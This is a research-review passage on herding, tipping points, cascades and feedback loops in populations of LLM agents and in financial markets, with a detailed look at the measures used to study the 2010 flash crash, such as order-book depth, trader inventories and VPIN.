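The first 30 agents had a large effect on later ones. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' shares had a correlation of 0.998 with later agents' shares, while the independent shares had a correlation of only 0.12 with those in the influence worlds. A high early correlation doesn't prove influence by itself, since agents with the same tastes would also agree with the first 30. GPT-5's early correlation was 0.82 under weak influence, but its correlation with the independent shares was even higher, at 0.89.

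Human choices moved back towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Van de Rijt calculated that chance alone would limit the correlation to about 0.8 in samples of this size, so people had corrected almost fully under weak influence. Among the LLMs, the changes went in both directions and averaged about zero under strong influence. A lack of change is a worse sign for Gemma 3 4B than for GPT-5, which had stayed fairly close to its baseline and had little to correct.

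### Capability, and the limits of the human comparison

More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a composite capability index and its KL divergence was −0.85. Under weak influence it was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. Reasoning models also tended to score higher on the index, so the effects of reasoning and capability can't be separated with only 13 models. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible to herding on tasks this simple, but warn that harder tasks, direct communication and incentives to conform could make them more susceptible.

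The main results held after two changes to the set-up. Making the non-reasoning models' answers less random changed their mean KL divergence only slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut the mean across all models from 1.19 to 0.75 but barely changed their ranking.

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data only as a rough benchmark, because the two experiments differed in several ways:

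- People heard songs by real bands, while the agents read generated lyrics.
- People decided whether to download a song for themselves, while the agents decided whether to recommend it to others.
- People could try as many songs as they liked. They averaged nearly four, but the median was one. Every agent read exactly four.
- Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid and the agents saw a list.

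People also tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most models did not. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a preference for the top of the list. If so, the experiment understates the difference between people and LLMs. Only a human experiment with the same songs and task could settle this.

LLM agents herded less than people in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, but not in this one. The difference in task may also help explain this, since choosing a song has no correct answer and the agents earned nothing for a good choice.

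The baseline is an imperfect measure of a song's appeal. Independent agents choose what to read by title alone, so a song with good lyrics and a dull title does badly. If later agents choose such a song because of the counts, KL divergence rises even though the recommendations may have improved.

### How few agents can overturn a convention?

Some populations need to agree, and what they agree on matters less. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a word and score points if the words match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with 24 LLM agents that remembered their last five rounds. The whole population soon settled on one word. Some words won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. A baseline of agents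 run independently would not show this bias, which appears only once the agents interact.

To test how stable a convention is, experimenters add a committed minority, agents that always use a different word. The critical mass is the smallest share of such agents that makes the rest switch to that word. In laboratory experiments with people, it was 25 per cent. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 2 to 67 per cent in LLM populations.

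A population's critical mass depends on both the old word and the new one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found pairs of words where a small minority could switch the population from one to the other, but the reverse switch required a majority. Sometimes a smaller minority could succeed by first moving the population to a third word. Testing a convention against only one rival can therefore make it look harder to overturn than it is.

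In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues instead placed 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks where each could interact only with its neighbours. Querying an LLM for every move would have been impractical, so they used tables of the probability that each of four models would choose each word after any given history. The tables came from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which found that outcomes become predictable above a certain population size.

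The critical mass depended heavily on the committed agents' positions. The table gives its median over all models, word pairs and directions, for 10,000 agents.

| Position of committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with few large hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | 15% |

The critical mass varied widely around these medians. With committed agents on the largest hubs, the mean was 9 per cent, three times the median, so some conventions were much harder to overturn than others. The critical mass is the minority size at which half of the repeated runs switch, so a slightly smaller minority may still sometimes succeed.

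For three of the four models, agents took longer to agree on sparse networks, up to 12 times longer than when any two agents could meet. But slower agreement didn't always make a convention more robust. With committed agents in random positions, the median critical mass for Phi-4's preferred words was 13 per cent when each agent had four neighbours and 29 per cent when any two agents could meet. The pattern was reversed for Llama 3.1's preferred words, at 31 and 24 per cent respectively.

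Whether the agents agreed sometimes depended on the network. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "young" and "old" never settled on one word when any two could meet, but always did when each had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues kept reshuffling the neighbours, the agents again failed to agree. These results come from a game with two words and no incentive beyond matching, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for real deployments.

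### Predicting a cascade from one agent's answers

An LLM agent, unlike a person, can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier answers. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses this to predict whether a social media post would spread among 1,000 agents. Baumann and Starnini told an agent running on Mistral 7B, a small open model, how many of the accounts it followed had supported the post, then asked whether it would share the post. They asked each question 200 times, for nearly every number of followed accounts up to 155 and every possible number of supporters among them.

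Whether the agent shared a post depended on more than the percentage of followed accounts that had shared it. The agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of 10 followed accounts had done so, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

In the simulated network, agents decide again whether to share a post each time another account they follow shares it. If an agent would share with probability 0.2 after the first share and 0.5 after the second, the probability that it has shared after both is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a standard theory of cascades, which predicted the final size of cascades in full LLM simulations well, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach half the population.

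The theory also gives a loop gain, G′. If one additional connection to a sharer leads to G′ more such connections on average, the cascade amplifies a small change in the agents' responses by a factor of 1 / (1 − G′), the same multiplier as in the example of the falling share. The value of G′ comes from measured responses and the structure of the network, not from an assumption. It reaches 1 at the tipping point, where small measurement errors also affect the prediction most.

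Simpler measurements gave unreliable predictions. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predicted size of the cascade changed by 17 to 38 percentage points on average in the network with hubs. Averaging usually overstated how easily posts spread, but for a post about gun rights on a sparse network, it failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the population. An agent with three contacts shared that post 82 per cent of the time after one of them had shared it, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other three posts.

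Group size may matter as well. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that three models' tendency to follow the majority stayed about the same or strengthened slightly as their group grew from 20 to 500 agents. Baumann and Starnini cite earlier work in which the tendency weakened in larger groups. Until someone explains the difference, applying responses measured at one group size to another seems risky.

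The accuracy of the full prediction is less surprising given that the agents had only the post and the two numbers in the question. Deployed agents may also remember past exchanges, read each other's arguments and run on different models, each of which would add something to measure. Even without these complications, the method took about two million queries per post.

### What can be measured on a single live system

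Salganik and colleagues point out that the real world provides only one history. That rules out some of these measures for a live system and restricts others.

| Measure | What it requires | Possible on one live system? |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | Current counts | Yes |
| Early against later choices | Counts over time | Yes |
| KL divergence and self-correction | Counts and an independent baseline | Only with a separate baseline |
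| Unpredictability | Several parallel worlds | No |
| Critical mass | Repeated runs with committed agents | No |
| Predicted cascade size | Measured responses and a map of the network | Yes, if both are available |

The two measures that need only the live counts are also the hardest to interpret, because shared tastes can raise both without any influence.

An operator that controls the agents could hide the counts from a random sample of them and use that sample's choices as a continuously updated baseline. KL divergence and self-correction could then be measured while the system runs. Measuring unpredictability would still require splitting the population into groups that can't see each other. The split would deprive the agents of some useful information, but it would also keep a cascade in one group from spreading to the rest.

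## How much of the turbulence do the agents cause themselves?

Analysts can't get a baseline for a live market by hiding information from some of the agents, as they can with a song recommender, because a trader who can't see prices can hardly trade. Instead, they search the record of prices and trades for signs that earlier activity caused later activity. The most familiar sign, that large price changes come in groups, is weak evidence of how much turbulence the agents cause themselves.

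### Clustering and fat tails

Volatility clustering makes the size of tomorrow's price move easier to predict than its direction. The usual check for it is the autocorrelation of absolute returns, which is the correlation between the size of one period's return and the size of the next. If a share moves by 1 per cent a day for four days and then by 4 per cent a day for the next four, the autocorrelation is 0.63. If the same eight moves alternate between small and large, it is −0.88.

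A second check asks how long a disturbance lasts. It uses a model called GARCH(1,1), in which the expected variance of returns depends on the latest surprise and on the previous variance:

σₜ² = ω + α × εₜ₋₁² + β × σₜ₋₁²

Here σₜ² is the expected variance in period t, εₜ₋₁ is the unexpected part of the previous return, and the analyst estimates ω, α and β from the data. The sum α + β is the persistence, the fraction of any excess variance that carries over to the next period on average. The excess halves in ln 2 / −ln(α + β) periods.

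A share with ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90 has a normal variance of 1, which means it typically moves by about 1 per cent a day. A fall of 4 per cent on an ordinary day raises the next day's expected variance to 0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.20. The excess of 1.20 then shrinks by 2 per cent a day, because the persistence is 0.98, and takes about 34 days to halve. It would take about 14 days at a persistence of 0.95 and about 69 days at 0.99.

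Returns also have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. Kurtosis, which measures this, is the average fourth power of the returns' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. If a share moves by 1 per cent on 98 days and by 10 per cent on two, up and down equally often, its kurtosis is about 23. Without those two days it would be 1. Because kurtosis depends so heavily on a few days, it is unreliable in a short record.

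Human markets show both patterns, so designers of market simulators try to reproduce them. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a checklist for realistic simulated markets, which requires an autocorrelation of absolute returns above 0.1 for the first five lags, a GARCH persistence typically between 0.95 and 0.99, and a kurtosis far above 3. In the paper's examples from Chinese share indices, kurtosis ranges from about 7 to about 151.

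These patterns can have several causes. News arrives in bursts, and one trade can prompt others. Traders also switch between styles, so a market may be calm while most of them trade on value and turbulent once many follow trends. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that LLM agents only partly switch styles for the reasons that behavioural finance attributes to people. A market of LLM agents could therefore show the same clustering as a human one for different reasons. Clustering suggests that a simulation is realistic in one respect. It would suggest danger only if it were stronger than in a comparable human market, and even then either the agents or the news could have caused it.

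### What simulated markets of LLM agents reproduce

The best-known example, *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave 100 GPT-4o agents profiles based on real Chinese investors and let them trade ten share indices over a simulated five months of 2023. The agents read real news from the period and discussed the market in a forum. Returns had fat tails, and the GARCH persistence was "close to 1", though the paper gives no exact figure.

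Five months contain only about a hundred trading days, or roughly three times the half-life of a volatility shock at a persistence of 0.98. In so short a record, one lasting change in the level of volatility would push the persistence estimate towards 1, because the model would fit the change as a shock that had not yet faded. The set-up also limits extreme returns, since prices could move by at most 10 per cent a day and a run stopped early if any price passed a set limit. Yang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 agents, but for that run they report how well the simulated index tracked the real one (a correlation of 0.77), not whether volatility clustered.

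Yang and colleagues found that the agents' optimism rose and fell with prices. They interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which optimists buy, the price rises, and the rise makes them more optimistic. But the correlation can't show whether optimism or prices moved first. In a separate test, the researchers replaced some of the news with alarming rumours and sent these to the best-connected agents. The ratio of sales to purchases rose from 0.495 to 0.997, and prices fell sharply. This shows that agents react to rumours. Measuring how much the agents' reactions to each other add to the effect would require repeating the test with the forum switched off and the displayed prices fixed in advance.

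Cao and colleagues report figures for their own simulator, in which an LLM interprets the news once for each type of small investor and fixed rules turn that interpretation into individual orders. Over 117 trading days in the first half of 2025, the autocorrelation of absolute returns from one day to the next was 0.173 in the simulation and 0.151 in the real market. These figures are close, but with only 117 days, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.09 in either direction, so neither is clearly different from zero. The daily returns of the two markets had a correlation of −0.130, so the simulation did not follow the real market from day to day. The simulation also failed another item on the checklist, because its correlation between trading volume and the size of price moves was 0.07, below the required 0.2.

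In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) fitted a simple artificial trader to trading decisions collected from DeepSeek and GPT-4o. The trader followed trends, copied its peers and sold after making a profit. When orders moved the price moderately, excess kurtosis, a measure of fat tails, was about zero. When Itkin made the price more sensitive to orders, excess kurtosis rose above 7, although the trader's rule had not changed. Fat tails can therefore depend on the market as much as on the agents in it, and a test of the agents alone would miss them.

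Itkin also suggests checking whether agents without any meaningful behaviour produce the same statistic. In one simulated economy, a much-cited link between unemployment and output followed from the accounting rules, whatever the agents did. The same check would show whether real news or the trading rules are enough to make volatility cluster.

Volatility is just as ambiguous. In the market commentary experiments in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, volatility rose with the share of LLM agents even when the commentary was harmless. Some of that rise was probably desirable, since a price that follows jumps in the asset's value moves more than one that ignores them. False commentary raised volatility further for two of the three models. Volatility can also stay almost unchanged while the worst losses grow, as happened with a simulated layer of AI advisers described in a later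 section.

### The agents' share of a price move

The loop gain gives a direct answer to the question of how much the agents add. If F is the first change, T the total change and κ (the Greek letter kappa) the loop gain, every part of T provokes a further κ of itself, so

T = F + κT, and therefore T = F / (1 − κ).

The agents' part is T − F, which equals κT. So if the feedback is positive and κ is below 1, the loop gain is the fraction of the final movement that the agents caused. In the example of the falling share, they caused 60 per cent of it.

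In a simulation, an experimenter can measure κ in two ways. One is to multiply the agents' response by its effect on the price. If each of 100 agents sells 3 shares for every 1 the price falls, and each share sold lowers the price by 0.002, then κ is 100 × 3 × 0.002 = 0.6. The other is to apply a known shock and see where the price settles. If an artificial fall of 1 per cent ends as a fall of 4 per cent, κ is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Both methods become less useful as κ approaches 1. If an estimate of 0.90 might be off by 0.05, the market could be multiplying shocks by anything from about 7 to 20.

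Ross and colleagues measured one of the two ingredients, the models' response to mispricing, in shares per unit of the gap. The other, the effect of an order on the price, was a setting in their simulation. Their agents respond to the whole remaining gap between price and value, not only to the latest change, and their price formula implies that each round multiplies the gap by

1 − (response × price effect).

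If the product of the agents' response and the price effect is 0.5, half of the gap remains after one round. Between 1 and 2, the price overshoots but still converges. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had a response of 1.51, so a market of Gemini agents would become unstable at a price effect above 1.32. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a response of 1.15, the threshold would be 1.74. By this calculation, the strong response that made Gemini's prices the most accurate would also make it the first to destabilise a market with few standing offers. Limits on cash and shares would stop the swings from growing forever.

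*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found a threshold in the number of agents needed to crash a simulated market, as one would expect given that the gain rises with the number of agents. In one of its settings, 200 DeepSeek agents reacting to a headline crashed the market in 4 per cent of runs, and 400 did so in every run. Deeper markets took more agents to crash. Spreading out the agents' decisions made crashes less frequent, but only up to a certain number of agents. When each agent traded at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 per cent of runs and 600 did so in 97 per cent.

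A threshold can appear even if the agents aren't reacting to each other. If the headline makes every agent sell 10 shares and the order book can absorb 3,000, then 200 agents do no harm but 400 do, without any feedback. A live test in the same study, with more than 10,000 separate decisions by GPT-5.6 Luna, did include feedback, because the agents saw prices that their own trades had already moved. Comparing it with a run where the agents saw only the original price would show how much the feedback contributed.

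Neither way of measuring κ is practical for real markets. A large gain should produce runs of falling prices, but successive returns are nearly uncorrelated in most markets, as they were in the cryptocurrency data. Presumably, either other traders exploit any such pattern until it disappears, or the feedback ends before the next recorded price. The number of trades is easier to work with because busy moments tend to follow busy moments.

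### Counting the events that events trigger

A Hawkes process is a model of events that make further events more likely. It came from statistics, and researchers have applied it to earthquakes and their aftershocks, epidemics and social media posts as well as trades. The expected number of events per unit of time is

rate(t) = μ + n × Σ h(t − tᵢ).

The background rate μ covers events from outside, such as orders placed because of news. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ, and the function h describes how the effect of an event fades. Because h totals 1 over time, n is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. This number is called the branching ratio, and it corresponds to the loop gain for price changes. As with the loop gain, the series 1 + n + n² + … adds up to 1 / (1 − n), which here is the average number of events in a cluster started by an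 outside event, including that event.

| Branching ratio | Average events per cluster | Share of events triggered by others | Variance of counts divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 80% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% | 100 |

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) simulates such streams, each averaging two events per second. At a branching ratio of 0.3, the events are spread almost evenly. At 0.9, long silences separate bursts that reach 20 to 30 events per second, but an operator who monitored only the average would see no change.

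If the ratio n exceeds 1, activity grows exponentially but stays finite over any limited time. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, shows that if the effect of each event fades exponentially, the growth rate is (n − 1) divided by the memory time. With a ratio of 1.2 and a memory of one minute, activity doubles about every three and a half minutes. If agents respond within a second and the memory shrinks to one second, activity doubles about every three and a half seconds.

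Real systems have several kinds of events. *Modelling Regime Shifts in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets with State-dependent Hawkes Processes* (2026) estimates a separate ratio for each pair of event types. A purchase triggered an average of 0.40 further purchases in the quietest state of the market and 0.46 in the most stressed. A new buy order triggered between 0.62 and 0.68 others, with the highest figure in the normal state. Whether the whole system is stable depends on all the ratios together. For example, if each purchase triggers 0.4 purchases and 0.3 sales, and each sale triggers 0.4 sales and 0.3 purchases, every event triggers 0.7 others. In general, the system is stable if the spectral radius of the table of ratios is below 1.

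A simpler way to estimate n uses only event counts. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) uses a method that Hardiman and Bouchaud published in 2014, which divides time into windows and counts the events in each. If the windows are much longer than the memory, the variance of the counts divided by their mean approaches 1 / (1 − n)², as in the last column of the table. For example, if a platform's hourly trade counts have a mean of 40 and a variance of 1,000, the ratio is 25, so n is 1 − 1/√25 = 0.8.

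### Are real markets always close to the limit?

Researchers disagree about the branching ratio of real financial markets. Filimonov and Sornette found that it had risen over the years towards the limit of 1, which would mean that markets increasingly reacted to their own activity. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud found it close to 1 throughout. A reply to their paper argued that the estimate depends on the length of the memory and on changes in background activity, which nobody observes directly.

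The length of the memory affects the estimated ratio. If the model assumes that a trade can trigger others for hours rather than seconds, it will attribute many more events to earlier trades and fewer to the background. In one of Sornette's simulated records, the estimated ratio during a burst was 1.28 when the method was given the true memory. When the method also had to estimate the memory, its estimate was two and a half times too long, and the ratio rose to 1.71. The growth rate was the same in both cases, so the finding that the ratio exceeded 1 was more reliable than the ratio's exact value.

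Changes in the background rate can mislead even more. Suppose trades never trigger each other, but the background rate alternates between 20 per hour at quiet times and 60 at busy ones. The hourly counts average 40, and their variance is 40 from chance plus 400 from the alternation. Dividing 440 by 40 gives 11, and the formula returns a branching ratio of 0.70 for a market with no feedback. The same error would occur with agents that all wake up when a news feed updates. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* corrects its counts for outside variation, such as the economic cycle.

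Sornette, a party to the dispute, has since added another explanation. He simulated records in which the ratio was 0.65 except during one burst, when it was 1.35 for eight memory times. Methods that assume a constant ratio gave a median estimate of 0.96, although the true average over time was 0.79, and their estimates were consistent with a ratio of 1 in 86 per cent of the records. An estimate near 1 could therefore come from a market that is permanently fragile or from one that is mostly calm with short runaway episodes. An operator needs to know which, because a brief trading halt might be enough for the mostly calm market but would hardly help the fragile one.

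The timing of events can help to separate feedback from outside surges, because only triggered events follow a trigger with a typical delay. When Sornette's method allowed for either a burst of feedback or a burst of outside events, it misclassified outside bursts as runaway episodes less than 1 per cent of the time. However, an outside surge could still look like feedback if the method used the wrong delays. This seems to me the main obstacle to using the ratio on AI agents, whose reaction times may change whenever a developer updates a model.

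### What logs of agent actions would need to contain

At a minimum, the method needs a precise timestamp for every action, synchronized clocks across operators, and a record of outside events such as news. By Sornette's formula, a burst must also contain about 56 events for a 50% chance of detection if its ratio is 1.35, and about 2,000 if its ratio is 1.05. Active agent populations could produce that many quickly.

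Logs of AI agents could record what each agent had read before it acted, which trade records don't. The time-stamped inputs, messages and memory records that Ren and colleagues recommend would narrow down which earlier events could have triggered an action. If the logs identified the trigger exactly, Sornette's formula implies that about 30 events, instead of 56, would be enough at a ratio of 1.35.

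An agent that has read ten messages may have reacted to only one of them, so the operator would also have to replay decisions with and without a given event. Suppose an agent places an order in 60 per cent of replays with a particular trade and 20 per cent of replays without it. That trade accounts for 0.4 orders. If two agents saw it and responded in the same way, it triggered 0.8 orders. The average of this figure over many trades is the branching ratio. This method would avoid guessing the memory but would require many extra queries.

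Clear published estimates of the branching ratio from LLM agents' action logs are hard to find. Researchers have mostly used Hawkes processes to make simulated agents behave realistically. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) fits one to participation records and uses the fit to calibrate its agents. *HawkesLLM* (2026) models the timing of events in a text simulation with a version that has several interacting sources, and checks that the spectral radius implies stability. In both papers the branching ratio helps drive the simulation, so estimating it from the simulation's output would reveal little about the LLMs.

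Even simulations without a built-in Hawkes process have a timing problem. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) reports that LLM agents in a simulated email network respond too readily, and that querying them all at fixed intervals may inflate their activity. Querying the agents together makes them act in bursts, so a branching ratio calculated from the logs would partly measure the query schedule.

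## What do measures built for flash crashes detect?

Estimating a branching ratio takes many events and accurate timestamps, and analysts usually do it after the fact. A flash crash can be over within minutes, so exchanges need simpler measures they can track in real time. Many of the measures in use come from attempts to explain the crash of 6 May 2010 or to detect the next one.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

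The collapse started in the E-mini, a futures contract, then worth about $55,000, that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. Two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published a joint account of the day. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), examined records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts. The table combines both sources and gives times in New York time.

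| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Standing offers to buy are worth $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion that morning |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts ($4.1 billion) |
| 2:42 | The fastest traders, who had been buying, begin to sell |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy offers remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
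| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:46 | Longer-term buyers begin to push the price up |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to where it was before the fall |

The price fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes before the pause. On the three previous days, the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices had averaged 1.54 per cent. The recovery took about 22 minutes.

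A monitor that followed only the E-mini would have missed part of the crash. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came after the E-mini had begun to recover.

Order-book depth, the quantity of standing offers, showed the danger most clearly. By the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of 43 per second. At that rate, it alone would have used up the remaining buy offers in about 24 seconds. Depth is also easy to monitor, because the exchange publishes the offers at the ten price levels on either side of the last trade.

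However, traders can cancel their offers at any time, so depth can disappear without any trades. Depth had also more than halved before the program started, on a day that was already volatile. Whether a decline of that size is a useful warning depends on how often it happens without a crash.

### How much the fast traders could hold

An account's inventory is the number of contracts it has bought minus the number it has sold since the start of the day. Kirilenko and colleagues looked for accounts that traded often but kept their inventories close to zero. They called the 16 most active of these "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers".

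The 16 fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, and the market makers never more than 1,500. The program was set to sell 75,000. Anyone who knew these limits could have seen that the intermediaries would not absorb the sale for long.

The table below, from an earlier presentation by Kirilenko and colleagues, covers trades from 2:32 to the pause. "Fundamental" traders are those that ended the day with a large net purchase or sale compared with their trading volume.

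| Type of trader | Sold | Bought | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | 94,101 | 10,502 | −83,599 |
| Fundamental buyers | 28,694 | 78,359 | +49,665 |
| Opportunistic traders | 189,790 | 221,236 | +31,446 |
| Fast traders | 152,436 | 153,804 | +1,368 |
| Market makers | 32,489 | 33,694 | +1,205 |
| Small traders | 1,032 | 947 | −85 |

Fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The opportunistic traders bought over 90% of the difference, but only at much lower prices. Many of them were probably selling shares at the same time to profit from the price gap between futures and shares, which would have spread the fall to the stock market.

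This imbalance explains the crash well, but nobody could have calculated it live, because an account's position at the end of the day determines whether it counts as a fundamental seller. The inventories of fast traders and market makers could be calculated live, since Kirilenko and colleagues identified those accounts from the three previous days. Tracking them requires account identities, which are available to the exchange but not the public. The operator of a platform for AI agents would also have them.

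Monitoring the fast traders' behaviour instead of their inventories would have revealed little during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues estimated how these traders' inventories moved with the price from second to second, and found no significant change in the relationship when the price collapsed, although the market makers' behaviour did change.

### Why volume misled

Traders exchanged 498,542 contracts between 2:32 and the pause, eight times as many as in the same minutes on the three previous days. High volume usually suggests that a seller will find buyers easily, but much of this volume came from traders who bought contracts and quickly resold them. The fast traders' purchases and sales totaled about 306,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only 1,368. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, according to the regulators, they traded over 27,000 contracts and kept about 200.

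The selling program also relied on volume. It aimed for 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. CME Group, which runs the exchange, counted 73,880 contracts traded from 2:30 to 2:35 and 247,653 from 2:40 to 2:45. Nine per cent of those volumes is about 6,600 and 22,300 contracts, so the program's target more than tripled while buyers were disappearing.

A rule like this can create a feedback loop. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands five more times within the minute. Each sale then adds six contracts to the volume, and the program responds by selling 6 × 0.09 = 0.54 more in the next minute. If each contract changes hands 11 more times, the program sells 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 more. The loop gain is then above 1, so sales grow every minute until the program has nothing left to sell.

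Volume also does not distinguish a collapse from a recovery. The busiest five minutes began at 2:45, with 276,094 contracts traded, and the pause began only 28 seconds into that period.

### VPIN, a measure of one-sided trading

Market makers lose money when better-informed traders all take the same side. If they expect such losses they may withdraw their offers, so one-sided trading could precede a drop in depth. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, describe a measure of it called VPIN, for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading". The calculation has four steps:

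1. Divide the record of trades into buckets of equal volume. For the E-mini, a bucket held 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's trading.
2. Split each bucket into buys and sells. In the first version, all contracts traded in a minute counted as buys if the price rose over that minute and as sells if it fell. If the price didn't change, the previous minute's label applied.
3. Calculate each bucket's imbalance, |buys − sells| / (buys + sells).
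4. Average the imbalances of the last 50 buckets.

For example, a bucket of 1,000 contracts might fill in four minutes. The price rises in the first minute (300 contracts), stays the same in the second (100), falls in the third (400) and rises in the fourth (200). Counting the unchanged minute as buying gives 600 buys and 400 sells, so the imbalance is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the next two buckets have imbalances of 0.5 and 0.8, the average of the three is 0.5.

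The 2012 version replaced the second step with "bulk volume classification", which divides each minute's contracts between buys and sells according to the size of the price change. If the price rises by one standard deviation, for example, the method counts 84 per cent of the contracts as buys.

VPIN attracted attention because its developers wrote in 2011 that it had reached its highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 on the day of the crash, two minutes before the fall began. According to Andersen and Bondarenko's *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*, López de Prado told the press that it could be used to trigger trading halts.

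### The dispute over VPIN

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated the original version of VPIN from a complete record of trades. VPIN rose from below 0.40 early in the day to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had exceeded 0.53 on 26 earlier days since January 2008, about once a month, and it reached its record high only after the crash had ended.

They also showed that VPIN rises when trading speeds up, even if the trades stay the same. The table shows one bucket of 1,000 contracts from their paper.

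| Speed of trading | One-minute intervals in the bucket (the last may be incomplete) | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 |
| 2 times | 3 | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 2 | 0 |
| 4 times | 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 times | 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 times | 1 | 1.00 |

The second step causes this by giving all of a minute's trades the same label. If a bucket fills within one minute, every contract in it gets that label and the imbalance is 1, however balanced the trading was.

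This happened in 2010. On the three days before the crash, a bucket took nearly nine minutes to fill at the same time of day. If a bucket contains eight or nine minutes of equal volume, labelling each minute at random would produce an average imbalance of 0.27. In the busiest five minutes of the crash, traders exchanged about 55,000 contracts per minute, which is more than a bucket holds.

The fourth step explains why the peak came late. Fifty buckets contain 2 million contracts, and the fall filled only about 12.5 buckets. Even if each had an imbalance of 1 and replaced a bucket with an imbalance of 0, VPIN could have risen by only 0.25 before the pause.

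When Andersen and Bondarenko labelled equal blocks of volume instead of minutes, the measure's link with trading volume almost disappeared, and its correlation with volatility became negative. This version rose before the crash, but not to an extreme level.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) objected in their rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, that the critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate" and an analysis the three never performed. They also said that independent research, and even some of the critics' own results, supported VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) maintained in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* that VPIN doesn't improve volatility forecasts once a model includes current volume and volatility.

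The objection about methodology carries less weight because the newer version of VPIN did not give a clearer signal. Andersen and Bondarenko calculated that it had been higher on 49 earlier days than it was just before the crash, which made its level less unusual than the original version's. The critics' evidence on the narrower question of the record high is strong because they used a complete record of trades and otherwise reproduced the original pattern. VPIN may still indicate that trading has become difficult for market makers, but this is a more modest claim than predicting a crash.

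An operator could use AI agents' logs to see which side started each trade instead of guessing from prices. The operator would still need to check whether an imbalance measure adds anything to a simple count of trades.

### Extreme events in under 1.5 seconds

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for much shorter events in individual US shares. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8 per cent in less than 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between January 2006 and early February 2011, about 14 per trading day. Events became much more frequent at durations below about a second. People can't react that fast, so they took this as a sign that machines were responding to each other.

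Fixed thresholds make such events easy to count, but they exclude some larger falls.

| Fall in price | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| 100 to 99.1 in ten steps, within 1 second | Yes |
| 100 to 95 in ten steps, within 2 seconds | No, too slow |
| 100 to 95 within 1 second, with a small rise after the fifth step | No, the rise breaks the sequence |
| 100 to 90 in one trade | No, only one step |

The E-mini's fall in 2010 would not count as a single event either, because it lasted minutes. Shares normally move in steps of one cent, so ten steps down are a fall of 1 per cent for a share at $10 but only 0.1 per cent for a share at $100. Low-priced shares therefore meet the rule more easily, and the rule does not adjust for how much a share normally moves.

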